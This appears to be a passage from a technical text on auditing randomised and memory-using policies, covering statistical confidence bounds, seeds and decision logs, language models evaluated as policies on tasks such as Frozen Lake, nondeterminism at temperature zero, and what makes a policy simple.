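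The bound also assumes that the auditor tests one policy once. If a team trains ten policies that each fail on 1% of runs and tests each on 300 runs, the chance that at least one passes without a failure is about 40%. The team should choose its candidate first and then test it on new runs.

Rare histories are hard to audit if the limit has to hold after each of them. The drone in the first section met storms on only 1% of its flights. To show with 95% confidence that the crash probability in a storm is below 1%, an auditor needs about 300 storm flights without a crash, which means about 30,000 flights in total. Starting simulations in a storm requires far fewer runs. If the policy has memory, each simulation must also start with a memory value that the policy could have at that moment, or it tests a situation that never occurs.

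### Seeds and logs

A fixed seed makes a test repeatable, but it can also hide most of what a randomised policy does. Suppose each delivery robot in a large fleet chooses its route at random when first switched on, taking route b permanently with probability 1/4 and route a otherwise. The auditor tests one robot with one seed. With probability 3/4, that robot always takes route a and completes 3,000 trips without an unsafe one, so the auditor reports an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of unsafe trips. Across the fleet, the rate is 10%. The auditor should have tested many seeds, and a few trips with each would have been enough.

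If the software instead resets the seed before every decision, the robot follows a fixed rule, like the robot that restarted with the same seed before every trip. A certificate for that rule is valid as long as the deployed robot uses the same seed in the same way. The certificate does not cover the randomised policy, and if the specification requires randomisation, the seeded version may not meet it.

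To make it possible to investigate an incident later, a controller with memory or randomness should record for each decision:

- the state as the policy saw it, including any sensor errors
- the memory value before and after
- the probability of every action
- the random number it drew, or the seed and the position in the sequence
- the action it took and the version of the software.

The logged probabilities let an auditor tell bad luck from a fault. For example, a robot that is meant to choose route b with probability 0.25 might have an accident there. If the log shows 0.25, the accident is part of the risk the designer accepted, but if it shows 0.6, something went wrong before the robot randomly chose its route.

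An auditor can also compare the log with the policy. If the policy chooses route b with probability 0.25, the robot should take it about 2,500 times in 10,000 trips, and the count will be within about 85 of that in 95% of such periods. If the robot took route b 2,700 times, the generator or the policy should be checked. The operator also has to protect the log so that an opponent can't learn the seed.

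### Language models as policies

In their 2025 study, Gross and colleagues applied the chain-building workflow to five small language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. For each state, a program prompted the model with a description of the task and the state, then read an action from the reply. If the reply contained no valid action, a default action could be used. The researchers compared the language models with networks trained by reinforcement learning on three tasks: driving a taxi without running out of fuel, crossing a slippery four-by-four grid called Frozen Lake without falling into a hole, and trading stocks without going bankrupt.

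| Task | Probability of failure, language models | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0 for two models, 1 for three | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for one | 0.18 |
| Stock market | 0 for three models, 0.15 for one; one ran out of time | 0 |

The 0 on Frozen Lake is not a success, because the agent never reaches the goal in the opposite corner. That model's chain has only four states and ten transitions, which is what the rule "always go up" produces. Under this rule, the agent slides back and forth along the top row forever and never falls in. Someone who certifies only the safety limit could approve this policy.

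Querying the language models took most of the time. The 17 states of Frozen Lake took more than four hours for one model that reasons at length before it answers.

The scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. In Gross's 2026 experiments, two much newer models wrote networks that reached the highest possible probability of crossing Frozen Lake, 0.822, in all six runs. The scope of the 2025 study's certificates matters more. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply, which turned each language model into a fixed rule. An exact check of the randomised version would need the probabilities of the possible replies, which their software didn't provide. Their results therefore apply to each model only with one particular seed.

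The model also received a fresh prompt for each state, so it had no record of earlier steps. A deployed agent usually keeps its context (the text it has received and produced so far), which serves as memory. Suppose a customer service agent may refund each customer at most 100 euros in total. Tested with single prompts, it correctly approves a request for 40 euros every time. In deployment, the same customer may ask for 40 euros three times in one conversation, and the agent has to refuse the third request. Single-prompt tests can't show whether it will, because they only test how the agent acts without memory.

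An auditor can't check every history because there are too many. Even if a customer can send only one of ten messages at each of 20 turns, there are $10^{20}$ possible conversations. The auditor can instead sample whole conversations, including long ones in which the software shortens or summarises earlier text, since that changes what the agent remembers. Marzari and colleagues name Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as an open problem for formal verification. Transformers process histories of varying length, and their internal calculations don't fit the assumptions of existing tools.

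The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends stating limits for such agents as probabilities, because the same prompt can lead to different sequences of actions. Only one study among those it covers did so, by learning a Markov chain from an agent's behaviour and giving statistical bounds on the error. None of the studies checked an agent's plans with a probabilistic model checker such as Storm, though the survey describes this as feasible with chains learned from recorded runs. Such a chain would have to include whatever the agent remembers, or it would mix together histories that lead to different behaviour.

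### Temperature zero is not a fixed rule

Developers often set a language model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) every time. This removes the deliberate randomness, but the output can still differ between runs.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains why a model that always picks the most likely token can still give different outputs for the same prompt. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round each result, a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one ranks first, and all later text then builds on a different word. Setting a seed doesn't help, because no random draw is involved.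 The server needs calculations that give the same result for a request whatever batch it is in.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes such methods and calls exact repeatability a "tractable engineering problem". The methods slow the server, although one approach enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments without them in which a model's accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

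Repeatability problems also affect policies that are supposed to randomise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities change between runs on several types of hardware. The changes were negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, a range that policies often use when they need to randomise. If the delivery robot used a language model's token probabilities to choose its route at random, and the probability of route b drifted from 0.25 to 0.28, the share of unsafe trips would rise from 10% to 11.2%. A designer can avoid this by using the model to propose the options and an ordinary random number generator to choose between them.

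Another way to make an audit repeatable is to have the language model write a network that makes the decisions in its place. In 2026, Gross set the model's temperature to zero but still repeated each experiment with three seeds, because the cloud service didn't guarantee repeatable output. Once the model had written a network, though, the network's weights no longer changed, so anyone could repeat the check of that network and get the same answer.

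### What counts as simple

Randour doubts the common view that a policy is simple if it uses little memory and no randomisation. He objects that this view measures simplicity by the size of a Mealy machine, whose action function is just a table. By that measure all fixed rules are equally simple, because each has one memory value, even if one rule follows an obvious pattern and another follows none.

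He gives the example of a robot that has to reach the centre of a grid. If the coordinates run from −1,000 to 1,000, the table has about four million rows. A decision tree needs only a few tests, such as "if you are right of the centre, go left", and the same tree works on a grid of any size. Randomised policies can be just as short, since "take route b with probability 1/4" is a complete description of one. A fixed rule can also be a large neural network that nobody can read.

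Better notation makes a policy easier to build and read, as Randour argues, but it helps less with an exhaustive check. A counter from 0 to 1,000 takes one line of code, yet it can multiply the number of states in the chain by 1,001. The auditor may be able to shrink the chain by grouping states that behave alike, but must prove that the grouping is valid. The policy with the shortest description may therefore not be the one with the smallest chain. Randour says that there is still no theory of complexity that doesn't depend on the notation.

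A policy that uses memory can also be hard to explain even in a good notation. Azeem and colleagues write a finite-memory policy as a set of decision trees, some for choosing actions and others for changing the memory value. They tried this on several problems, including a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze and sees only the walls around it. The trees were short enough to turn into a few English sentences that described the policy completely, which was impossible with the original tables. But the sentences alone didn't make the behaviour clear. In one example, the agent first moves south and at some point turns east, then north, then west, and a person still had to work out from this description that it was going in circles.
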